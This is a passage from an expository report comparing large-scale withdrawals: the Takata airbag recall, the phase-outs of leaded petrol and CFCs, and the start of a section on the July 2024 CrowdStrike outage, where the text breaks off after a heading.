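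Buretta's team interviewed owners who had ignored repeated notices. Many took the letters for junk mail or a scam. Others thought a faulty airbag might simply fail to inflate, or that a seat belt would protect them. In a survey of owners with unrepaired cars, 40% gave inconvenience as their reason. Some owners had called a dealer, been wrongly told that no parts were available, and then disregarded later letters.

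### What raised the completion rate

Home visits had the largest measured effect. In Houston, carmakers that sent canvassers completed about 301 repairs for every 1,000 unrepaired cars, compared with about 32 for a group of carmakers that did not. The carmakers had chosen whether to canvass, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But repairs in the canvassed areas fell back to their old level when the visits stopped, so the visits probably caused the increase.

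The results also suggest that finding owners was harder than persuading them. Canvassers in Houston and South Florida targeted 5,120 cars and made 1,633 repair appointments. According to Buretta, this was 84% of the cars with accurate contact information, which implies that only about 1,940 cars, or 38% of those targeted, had it.

Matching the list of recalled cars against other records helped with the harder part of the recall, which was reaching owners. Insurers have their customers' addresses because they bill them. One carmaker used insurers' addresses for three mailings, and 13% to 20% of the cars in each were then repaired, compared with less than 2% when it used registration data. A toll-road operator in Virginia emailed about 37,000 account holders, and repairs rose more than eightfold.

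Repair rates also depended on who sent the recall letter, because owners who suspected a carmaker of trying to sell them something had less reason to suspect a public agency. By November 2020, motor vehicle departments in 18 states had put their logos on letters to more than 6.5 million owners, and repair rates typically doubled or tripled. Letters from the local water district had a similar effect in Compton, California.

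Mobile repair, in which a technician comes to the owner's home or workplace, made repairs more convenient. Where canvassers could offer it, three-quarters of the repairs that followed were done this way. Yet by January 2020 it made up less than 0.4% of all Takata repairs, because few dealers or contractors provided it. Home visits by canvassers were also limited. They were expensive, and the only carmaker with a national programme had ended it by mid-2020.

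These methods nonetheless raised the completion rate for the first ten priority groups to 79% by December 2020, excluding the General Motors vehicles. NHTSA's average for all vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022, including recalls of new cars, is 65.8%.

### "Do not drive" warnings and registration bans

Carmakers and NHTSA have also told owners of the most dangerous cars to stop driving them. In February 2026 the US arm of Fiat Chrysler (FCA), now part of Stellantis, extended this warning to all of its roughly 225,000 vehicles with unrepaired Takata airbags, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*. FCA US's *Stop-Drive for All Unrepaired Takata Airbag Equipped Vehicles* (2026) instructed dealers to tow each car in or repair it at the owner's home, and to offer a rental car if needed.

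Such warnings seem to work on many owners. One carmaker sent a high-risk group messages that included "Do Not Drive Your Vehicle", along with five brightly coloured postcards on five consecutive days. Within ten months it had repaired 83% of the cars, up from less than 7%. Buretta later described a do-not-drive group that reached a repair rate of 87% in seven quarters. It is hard to tell how much the warning itself contributed, since the same owners also received far more letters than others.

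A "do not drive" warning is only advice. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* reports another death, caused when the driver's airbag exploded in a 2006 Ford Ranger that was already under such a warning. In California alone, 115,000 vehicles have these warnings for Takata airbags or other defects, according to the California Office of Traffic Safety (2026).

Some other countries do compel owners to have recalled cars repaired. Australia and Japan refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and NHTSA credits the ban with Australia's completion rate of 99.9%. Germany withdraws the registration of cars whose owners ignore a recall. In the United States, a 2015 bill would have made recall repairs a condition of renewing a registration, but it did not become law. NHTSA warns that such a rule would hurt poorer households most, because they more often own older cars and may have no other way to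 get to work. California already refuses to renew a car's registration if its owner has ignored an emissions recall, but it has no such rule for airbag recalls.

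## The phase-out of leaded petrol

For about half a century, almost all the world's petrol contained lead, which oil companies added to make engines run smoothly. The United States removed lead from petrol for road vehicles in stages between 1973 and 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Drivers burn each tankful within weeks, so regulators mainly had to change what refineries made. Nobody had to track down individual units, as carmakers did with Takata's airbags. The phase-out still took decades, even though US sales of leaded petrol had already stopped once, in 1925, only two years after they began.

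### Why refiners added lead

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and then ignites it with a spark. If part of the mixture explodes on its own, the engine "knocks", which wastes power and can damage it. Higher compression gets more power out of the same fuel but makes knocking more likely. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knocking.

In the early 1920s, Thomas Midgley and other researchers at General Motors found that adding a small amount of tetraethyl lead to petrol prevented engine knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. General Motors and its partners set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive under a brand name that did not mention lead.

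Scientists already knew that lead was poisonous. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985) describes a warning that reached the US Public Health Service in October 1922, before sales began. The official responsible for such research declined to investigate, partly because a study might take a year, and recommended relying on industry data. The US Bureau of Mines ran tests, but General Motors paid for them, and the Ethyl Corporation obtained the right to approve the results before publication.

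### The suspension of 1925

In late October 1924, tetraethyl lead killed five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey that processed it, and severely poisoned 35 others. Some of the victims hallucinated, and newspapers called the product "looney gas". Workers had also died at plants run by DuPont and General Motors. New York City, Philadelphia and several other cities and states banned the sale of leaded petrol.

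The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales in May 1925. Rosner and Markowitz date the decision to a conference that the Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, held on 20 May. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), the report of the committee he then appointed, gives the date as 5 May and adds that the company had distributed about 300 million gallons by then.

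The suspension was voluntary. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told the conference that, as he understood it, the Surgeon General could neither forbid the fuel nor spend money on investigating it without an act of Congress. He said the government would have had the power to act if petrol were a food. He wanted manufacturers to prove that such a substance was harmless before selling it. Most of the public health experts thought it unfair to ban a useful product without proof that it hurt the public. The industry told them that oil was scarce and that lead made it go further.

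The committee had about seven months and examined 252 men. Most were drivers and garage workers in Ohio, where leaded petrol had been on sale longest, and the committee compared those who used it with those who did not. The other 61 men came from factories with a known lead hazard. Doctors looked for symptoms of poisoning, measured the lead in the men's faeces, and counted red blood cells with the speckled appearance that lead can cause. The examiners did not know which men had been exposed.

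About a third of the drivers in both groups excreted lead above the committee's lowest reporting level. The share was 71% among garage workers who handled leaded petrol, 47% among those who did not, and 98% among factory workers. The committee found no definite case of lead poisoning from using the fuel and concluded that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. Sales resumed in 1926.

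The study was careful for its time, but it could not have detected the main harm. All the subjects were adult men, though children turned out to be the most vulnerable, and none of the men had been exposed for much more than two years. Nobody yet had a way to detect a small loss of intelligence across a population, and the committee could not observe the effects of nearly every car burning leaded petrol.

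Howell and colleagues warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease "of a less obvious character", and that widespread use might create conditions very different from those they had studied. They said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged Congress to fund further work. The government never carried out this research. The Ethyl Corporation and scientists it employed did the later studies, so the interim finding became permanent in practice.

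Leaded petrol would have been much easier to withdraw in 1925 than it was later. Few cars needed it then, and Henderson told the conference that chemists at Yale knew of other substances that could prevent knocking. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from April 1925 in which Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

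### How industry came to depend on lead

Carmakers then built engines with higher compression, which needed high-octane fuel. Adding lead was a cheap way for refiners to supply it. Without lead, they would have had to process the petrol further and use somewhat more crude oil. Lead also protected the exhaust valve seats, the surfaces the valves close against, so engine makers could use softer metal there. By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year.

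Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, recounts that for about 50 years industry also provided virtually all the money for lead research, and that most of it went to Robert Kehoe. Kehoe was the Ethyl Corporation's medical director and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that Ethyl and DuPont helped fund. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, traces the industry's voluntary self-regulation to Kehoe's insistence that critics produce hard evidence of harm. Such evidence was difficult to produce while the industry funded most of the research.

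### Kehoe, Patterson and "normal" lead

Kehoe argued that lead was a normal part of the human body. He had found it in factory workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead. When critics objected that the factory might have contaminated these men, he tested people in a Mexican village far from any such factory and found lead in them too. He concluded that people had always absorbed lead and could cope with it, and that it did harm only above a threshold that few people outside certain factories would reach.

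Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), was measuring lead isotopes to determine the age of the Earth when he found far more lead in his samples and chemicals than theory predicted. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory to keep out stray lead, and came to suspect that other scientists' samples were contaminated. The Mexican villagers were also a poor comparison group, because they ate from pottery that contained lead.

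Patterson said that what Kehoe called "normal" was merely typical. Caltech's *Lead*, an October 1965 summary of his argument, puts the average American's body burden of lead at about 100 times the natural level. Average blood lead was 0.25 parts per million, and doctors recognised poisoning at 0.5 to 0.8, or two to three times the average. That was a very small safety margin for a poison that almost everyone was absorbing.

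Patterson inferred the figure of 100. He had no blood from people who lived before metalworking, so he estimated their lead levels from how similar metals behave in rocks, food and the body. But other evidence supported him. Lead from Los Angeles air and from snow on a remote Californian mountain had the same isotopic make-up as lead from petrol, and differed from lead in prehistoric sediments on the ocean floor. Greenland's ice also showed a steep rise in lead in recent decades.

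Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for a journal and recommended publishing it so that readers could see its faults. According to Needleman, representatives of the Ethyl Corporation visited Patterson, who recalled that they tried to buy his support with research money. He then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. In 1966 both scientists testified before Edmund Muskie's Senate subcommittee. Kehoe said there was not the slightest evidence that people were absorbing more lead from traffic than in 1937. Patterson replied that city dwellers had more lead in their blood than other people, and that harm increases gradually with exposure instead of starting at a threshold.

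Later research showed that Patterson was right. The harm had been hard to detect because everyone was exposed to lead, so scientists could find hardly anyone with little lead in their blood for comparison.

### Catalytic converters and the first limits

The phase-out of leaded petrol began with efforts to reduce other pollutants in car exhaust. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhausts, and carmakers planned to comply by fitting catalytic converters, which turn harmful gases into less harmful ones. Lead coats the catalyst and ruins it, so in January 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required petrol stations to make unleaded petrol generally available by July 1974, in time for the 1975 models.

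This rule still allowed the sale of leaded petrol. Drivers of new cars could buy unleaded, but everyone else could keep using leaded, so lead would disappear only as old cars were scrapped. The EPA therefore also proposed to limit lead in petrol on health grounds.

*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009), by two officials who drafted that second rule when they were young, describes how much opposition it met. Drivers were queuing for petrol because of the Arab oil embargo, and opponents said that removing lead would make the shortage worse. They also warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, but only one did, a small and old one. Federal health officials opposed the rule too, partly because they feared it would divert attention from lead paint, which was then poisoning children severely enough to put them in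 hospital.

Bridbord and Hanson say the EPA thought Patterson was probably right but avoided relying on him because his findings were hard to convert into a limit on lead in petrol and the industry had spent years attacking them. Instead, the agency used newer studies of lead in roadside dirt and dust, which children swallow. EPA (1973) estimated that the limit would cost less than a tenth of a cent per gallon.

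A lead manufacturer sued, and in January 1975 a panel of three judges set the EPA's rule aside. The full appeals court restored it in March 1976. The EPA had planned to reduce the average lead content to 0.6 grams per gallon by July 1978. Large refineries later had until 1980 to meet a limit of 0.5 grams, and small ones had until 1982.

These limits let refiners average lead over all their petrol, including the unleaded kind, so the more unleaded they sold, the more lead they could put in the rest. In 1982 the EPA ended this by limiting leaded petrol to 1.10 grams of lead per gallon.

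### From 1.10 grams to 0.10

By 1985 leaded petrol was declining more slowly than the EPA had expected, and the agency's forecast of lead use in 1988 was 67% higher than the one it had made three years earlier (EPA, 1985). Unleaded petrol was on sale at almost every petrol station, but leaded was usually cheaper and many drivers still bought it. About 16% of the vehicles that needed unleaded were running on leaded fuel, which wrecked their catalytic converters.

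The EPA reduced the limit to 0.50 grams per gallon from July 1985 and to 0.10 from January 1986. It still allowed some lead because some older engines and farm machines needed it to protect their valve seats. The agency had concluded from three studies that 0.04 to 0.07 grams per gallon was enough for this, according to GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors.

Some refineries could reduce lead much more easily than others, so the EPA let them trade lead credits. For example, under a limit of 0.50 grams per gallon, a refinery that made 10 million gallons with 0.30 grams per gallon would use 2 million grams less than allowed. It could sell that amount as credits to a refinery that still needed 0.70 grams per gallon for its own 10 million gallons. Together they would use as much lead as if each had used 0.50 grams per gallon.

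Refineries could trade lead credits from 1982. From 1985 they could also bank credits by reducing lead early, and use them until the end of 1987. Some petrol therefore contained more than 0.10 grams after the limit took effect, but much of the reduction came sooner than the law required. Banking also let refineries with old equipment comply while they upgraded, which gave them less reason to fight the rule.

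### What the phase-out cost and what it saved

Before the EPA set the new limit, its economists estimated in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) that meeting the limit would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986. Americans bought more than 100 billion gallons of petrol each year, so the cost was roughly half a cent per gallon.

The expected benefits were far larger. Lead corrodes exhaust systems and fouls spark plugs, and the expected saving on maintenance alone was about $900 million, more than the whole cost to refiners. Savings on children's medical care and special schooling added about $600 million. Cleaner air and better fuel economy brought the total to about $1.9 billion. Lower blood pressure in adults would have added almost $6 billion, but the evidence for this was new, so the EPA asked for comments on it instead of relying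 on it.

The EPA expected the new limits to prevent almost a million cases of blood lead above 25 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) between 1985 and 1992. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) gives a figure of 172,000 children for 1986 alone. A later EPA review credited the analysis with adding $6.7 billion to the net benefits of regulation by supporting a much stricter limit.

Leaded petrol made up only 0.6% of sales by 1995, according to EPA (1996). Congress had banned it for road vehicles from 1 January 1996, by which time the ban cost almost nothing. The agency also reported that lead in children's blood had fallen by 70%. Bridbord and Hanson cite a 98% fall in the share of young children with more than 10 µg of lead per dL of blood between the late 1970s and 1999–2002. Reductions in lead in paint and food cans also contributed, but average blood lead closely followed the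 amount of lead in petrol, both in the United States and elsewhere.

The delay did serious harm. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person on average. People born between 1966 and 1970, when leaded petrol use was near its peak, had lost 5.9 points on average. These figures are modelled, partly because the researchers had to infer children's exposure from petrol sales for years before national blood surveys began. The surveys themselves measure lead from every source, including paint. Even if the true loss were half as large, it would far outweigh anything refiners saved by using lead.

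### The rest of the world

Other rich countries followed at different speeds. Japan had largely stopped using leaded petrol by the early 1980s, and the European Union banned it from 2000 with a few temporary exceptions. By 2002 China and India had also stopped, but many poorer countries had not. Their refineries were often old and state-owned, and few of their cars had catalytic converters, so there was little demand for unleaded petrol.

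That year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign with governments, oil companies and carmakers. The campaign was not binding, unlike the treaty that phased out CFCs, so UNEP offered technical help and tried to persuade governments that their older cars would run on unleaded petrol. Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped selling leaded petrol by 2006.

Those who still made money from lead resisted the phase-out. Innospec, by then the main remaining producer of tetraethyl lead, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped selling leaded petrol by 2016, leaving only a few countries that still sold it. Algeria was the last to stop, almost 97 years after the deaths in New Jersey.

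### Leaded fuel for small aircraft

Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel. Their standard fuel, 100LL ("low lead"), contains up to about 2.1 grams of lead per gallon, roughly 20 times the 1986 limit for car petrol. The US road-fuel ban did not cover aircraft, and they now account for most of the lead the country emits into the air.

Aircraft had no equivalent of the catalytic converter to force airports to stock unleaded fuel. The safety problem is also harder. A fuel that works in most engines may be acceptable for cars, because a driver can usually pull over if the engine fails, but it would not be acceptable for aircraft. Many small aircraft can use lower-octane unleaded fuel, but the high-performance ones that burn most of the fuel generally need 100 octane. Any replacement has to work in engines, tanks and seals designed decades ago.

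The FAA approved a 100-octane unleaded fuel for all piston aircraft in 2022. Four years later, only four airports sold it, according to a pilot's blog post, *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2* (Papaefstathiou, 2026). Papaefstathiou blames manufacturers, regulators and pilots' associations for putting short-term interests first. But there are practical obstacles too. Some users have reported damage to paint and sealants, and many airports have only one tank for this kind of fuel.

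A rival product, Swift Fuels' 100R, is gaining approvals model by model. In July 2026, the FAA added more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes to its approval list (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas*). European regulators extended their own approvals that October (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Expands Swift 100R Approvals in Europe*).

The FAA's final transition plan, published in July 2026, keeps the goal of ending the use of leaded aviation fuel by 2030. However, *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the plan does not yet set detailed schedules for the national phase or for Alaska, where many communities depend on small aircraft. Days before the plan was published, the FAA's deputy administrator called the existing timetable aggressive. Many of the remaining decisions depend on further testing and a second plan.

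A 2024 US act generally requires airports that sold the leaded aviation fuel 100LL in 2022 to keep selling it until the end of 2030 or until they offer an unleaded fuel that the FAA has approved for nearly all piston aircraft. In 1974 the EPA made petrol stations add unleaded petrol while leaded petrol was still on sale, but Congress has not required airports to stock an unleaded fuel.

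## The phase-out of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Companies used them for cooling, foam, sprays and cleaning. Under a 1987 treaty, the Montreal Protocol, rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. The limits fell in stages and applied to a small number of producers, as with lead in petrol. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only in the 2060s or 2070s.

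### How CFCs destroy ozone

Thomas Midgley, who had put lead in petrol, headed the General Motors team that developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs are barely toxic, do not burn and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers soon found other uses for them. CFC-12 cooled refrigerators and cars, CFC-11 formed the bubbles in insulating foam, and both were propellants in hairspray. CFC-113 cleaned circuit boards without damaging them.

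The same stability makes CFCs dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so air currents eventually carry them into the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up and contains most of the world's ozone. An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms (O₃), and the ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. CFCs destroy it as follows:

1. Ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom (Cl) off a CFC molecule.
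2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then react again from step 2. It can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound.

The damage is worst over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, and clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the less reactive chlorine compounds back into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, a closely related cycle destroys much of the ozone within weeks.

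### From a prediction to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. They based the argument on laboratory chemistry and production figures, before anyone had observed any ozone loss. CFC producers called it an unproven theory. DuPont, the largest of them, nevertheless told Congress that year that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health.

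The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Sprays made up roughly half of American CFC use and were the easiest part to give up. Propane and butane worked as propellants and cost less, and many shoppers had already switched to pumps and roll-ons. Refrigerators and electronics had no such cheap substitute, and uses other than sprays kept growing. Most of Europe also kept its CFC sprays. By 1987, world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 was back to about its 1974 level.

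The scientific case seemed to weaken in the meantime. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. It lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and to 2–4% in 1984.

In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third or more since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this, because none included the chemical reactions on cloud particles.

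Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before anyone had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Some scientists still thought that changes in winds or solar activity might explain it. That month, scientists sent a research aircraft into the hole and found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. They announced this two weeks after the signing. Unlike most of the experts at the 1925 conference on leaded petrol, governments accepted limits without proof of harm, based on a plausible mechanism and a large loss of ozone that they could not yet explain.

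Rich countries first agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1998. Because CFCs are long-lived, this would only have slowed their build-up. In London in 1990, these countries agreed to a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol limits each country's production and consumption of CFCs, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Officials could calculate consumption from the records of a few chemical companies and customs offices, without having to find the refrigerators that contained CFCs.

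The limits applied to CFCs as a group, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. A country could therefore first cut CFC use where substitutes were cheap and leave the difficult uses until later. This worked rather like the trade in lead credits among US refineries.

A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have gained by taking over the CFC production that members gave up. To prevent this, the treaty barred members from trading CFCs with non-members, and later from importing non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those that stayed out lost access to more suppliers and customers.

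Poorer countries had contributed little to the problem and needed cheap refrigeration. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person had an extra ten years to comply, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. China and India still refused to join without financial help. Both joined after the members created the Multilateral Fund in 1990, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching. In November 2026, members agreed on a budget for the fund of $695 million for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new money, the Ozone Secretariat reported.

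Members could also exempt uses that were essential for health or safety and had no acceptable substitute. The main example was the asthma inhaler, which used CFCs to propel the drug into the lungs. The last common CFC inhalers stayed on sale in the United States until the end of 2008, 13 years after the general phase-out. Their replacements were patented, so many patients paid more.

Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. If the members then tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, the decision binds all of them without further ratification. These rules allowed the halving agreed in 1987 to become a full phase-out so quickly. The US government had no similar obligation to follow up the 1926 study of leaded petrol.

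### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had opposed most attempts to restrict them. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March the company announced that it would stop making CFCs, for reasons that historians dispute.

DuPont itself cited the science. On 15 March a NASA-organised panel of more than 100 scientists had reported that ozone levels were falling over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and that CFCs were largely to blame for the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont had promised in 1974 to act on evidence of this kind, and one of its own scientists had taken part in the review.

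But DuPont had already begun to shift in 1986, when it endorsed some international limit on CFCs, and regulation better explains that step. Environmentalists had sued the EPA to make it act, and DuPont faced the prospect of strict rules that applied only in the United States. American producers had already lost sales to the 1978 spray-can ban while their European rivals kept selling. A treaty would at least restrict those rivals too.

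*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts more weight on profit. CFCs were a cheap commodity that many companies could make, and they brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The substitutes were harder to make and would sell for several times the price, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were available. DuPont had wound down its research on substitutes around 1980 for this reason, and said in 1986 that it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Limits on supply would also raise the price of the remaining CFCs, and Congress thought this windfall large enough to tax from 1990.

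In the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Parson doubts that DuPont had a decisive lead in substitutes. DuPont's British rival ICI was producing the main new refrigerant commercially at about the same time. Heckert's letter also counts against the profit explanation, because a company that already wanted a ban had no obvious reason to argue against deep cuts three weeks earlier.

The new evidence probably determined when DuPont gave in. The prospect of selling substitutes made giving in much cheaper. That prospect also helps explain why DuPont did not fight on as the Ethyl Corporation had, since the makers of tetraethyl lead had no comparable replacement to sell. A later episode is consistent with this explanation. In *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts*, Bartels reports environmental lawyer Durwood Zaelke's view that President Trump signed a law phasing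 down the next generation of refrigerants at the request of industry groups.

### Substitutes that warmed the climate

Many users found they did not need a similar chemical. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with water or changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning, and some foam makers switched to hydrocarbons. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. Manufacturers first turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which destroy less ozone because most of them break down before they reach the stratosphere, and to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. The treaty later required countries to phase out HCFCs too.

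HFCs are safe for the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, the usual replacement in car air conditioners, warms the climate more than 1,000 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The CFC-12 it replaced is several times more potent, so the switch did reduce warming. But by 2016 HFC consumption was rising by 10–15% a year. According to projections in the Ozone Secretariat's briefing, emissions without further controls would reach the equivalent of 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2050, almost three times the 2020 level.

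Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 to limit HFCs as well, after seven years of negotiation. Rich countries must cut production and consumption by 85% by 2036, and poorer ones by 80–85% by 2045 or 2047. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

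Twenty-nine years passed between the first limits on CFCs and an agreement on the chemicals that replaced them. Many inhaler makers switched from CFCs to HFCs, and then had to look for a new propellant again. The Ozone Secretariat once more lists inhalers among the difficult uses, because any new propellant has to meet strict safety standards.

### Remaining stock and slow decay

The treaty stopped companies from making CFCs but let owners keep existing equipment until it wore out. This made the phase-out far more acceptable and a recall unnecessary. It also left a large stock of CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and building foam, which leaks for decades. Demand for gas to refill old machines supported a busy smuggling trade into the United States in the 1990s.

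Technicians can recover and destroy the gas, but this costs money and the treaty does not generally require it. Almost four decades after the treaty, the Multilateral Fund is helping 127 countries draw up inventories of used and unwanted chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's briefing.

Gas that has already escaped is beyond anyone's reach. CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 52 years, which means that roughly one fifty-second of it breaks down each year. If emissions stopped completely, the share left after *t* years would be e^(−t/52):

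- After 10 years, 83% would remain.
- After 36 years, half would remain (52 × 0.693 = 36).
- After 52 years, 37% would remain.
- After 100 years, 15% would remain.

Atmospheric CFC-11 peaked at about 268 parts per trillion in 1994. With no further emissions, it would have fallen to about 163 by 2020, since 26 years is half its atmospheric lifetime and e^(−0.5) is 0.61. The measured level in 2020 was about 224. Most of the difference came from old foam and equipment, but some came from factories that should not have been making CFC-11.

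### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues published evidence in *Nature* that someone was making it again. Without emissions, its concentration in the atmosphere should fall by about 1.9% a year. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by about 0.8% a year, as expected because old foam was still leaking CFC-11. After 2012 the decline slowed by about half, although the leaks should have been shrinking.

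Montzka and colleagues calculated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. A change in air circulation between the stratosphere and the lower atmosphere could also slow the decline in CFC-11 concentrations, and based on their more detailed models, it might account for up to half of the apparent increase. But it could not easily explain two other observations. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a northern source, and CFC-11 levels at an observatory in Hawaii had begun to rise and fall together with those of other industrial gases. The team suspected new production in eastern Asia.

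In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, using data from stations in South Korea and Japan. They compared the spikes in CFC-11 at each station with the path the wind had taken. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody could locate the rest of the global rise, because few stations elsewhere were close enough to industrial areas.

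The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies told its investigators that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and Montzka's team reported in 2021 that they had returned to roughly their earlier level.

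The treaty's reporting system had missed this production because it relies on what governments declare. Independent air measurements exposed it, but only about five years after it began. Scientists now also find more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, in the air than countries report. The treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations in November 2026 but could not reach a decision. According to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has warned that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing.

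Another source of emissions is legal, because the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products. The exemption assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption no longer holds. Such use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions would delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073.

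### When the ozone layer will recover

According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the treaty's most recent full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Reimann and colleagues' date of 2073 seems to refer to when ozone-destroying chemicals fall back to their 1980 level, which happens later than the recovery of ozone, so it is not directly comparable with the 2040 date.

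The Antarctic ozone hole may recover later than previously estimated. Cassella's *NASA Confirms* (2026) cites NASA's expectation that the hole could recover by the 2070s. Only the 55-page executive summary of the 2026 assessment has been published, and the full report is due at the end of the year (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the difference mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, and quotes NASA scientist Paul Newman's estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. Since 2000, those levels have fallen only about a third of the way to where they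 were before the hole appeared.

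## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and customers needed more than a week to get nearly all of them running again. Meanwhile, airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

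CrowdStrike did not recall Falcon, the security program that had received the faulty update, and customers kept using it. The outage is still useful evidence about withdrawal because it shows what happens when many organisations suddenly lose a system they rely on, and why cancelling an update may not repair what it has broken.

### How one file crashed Windows

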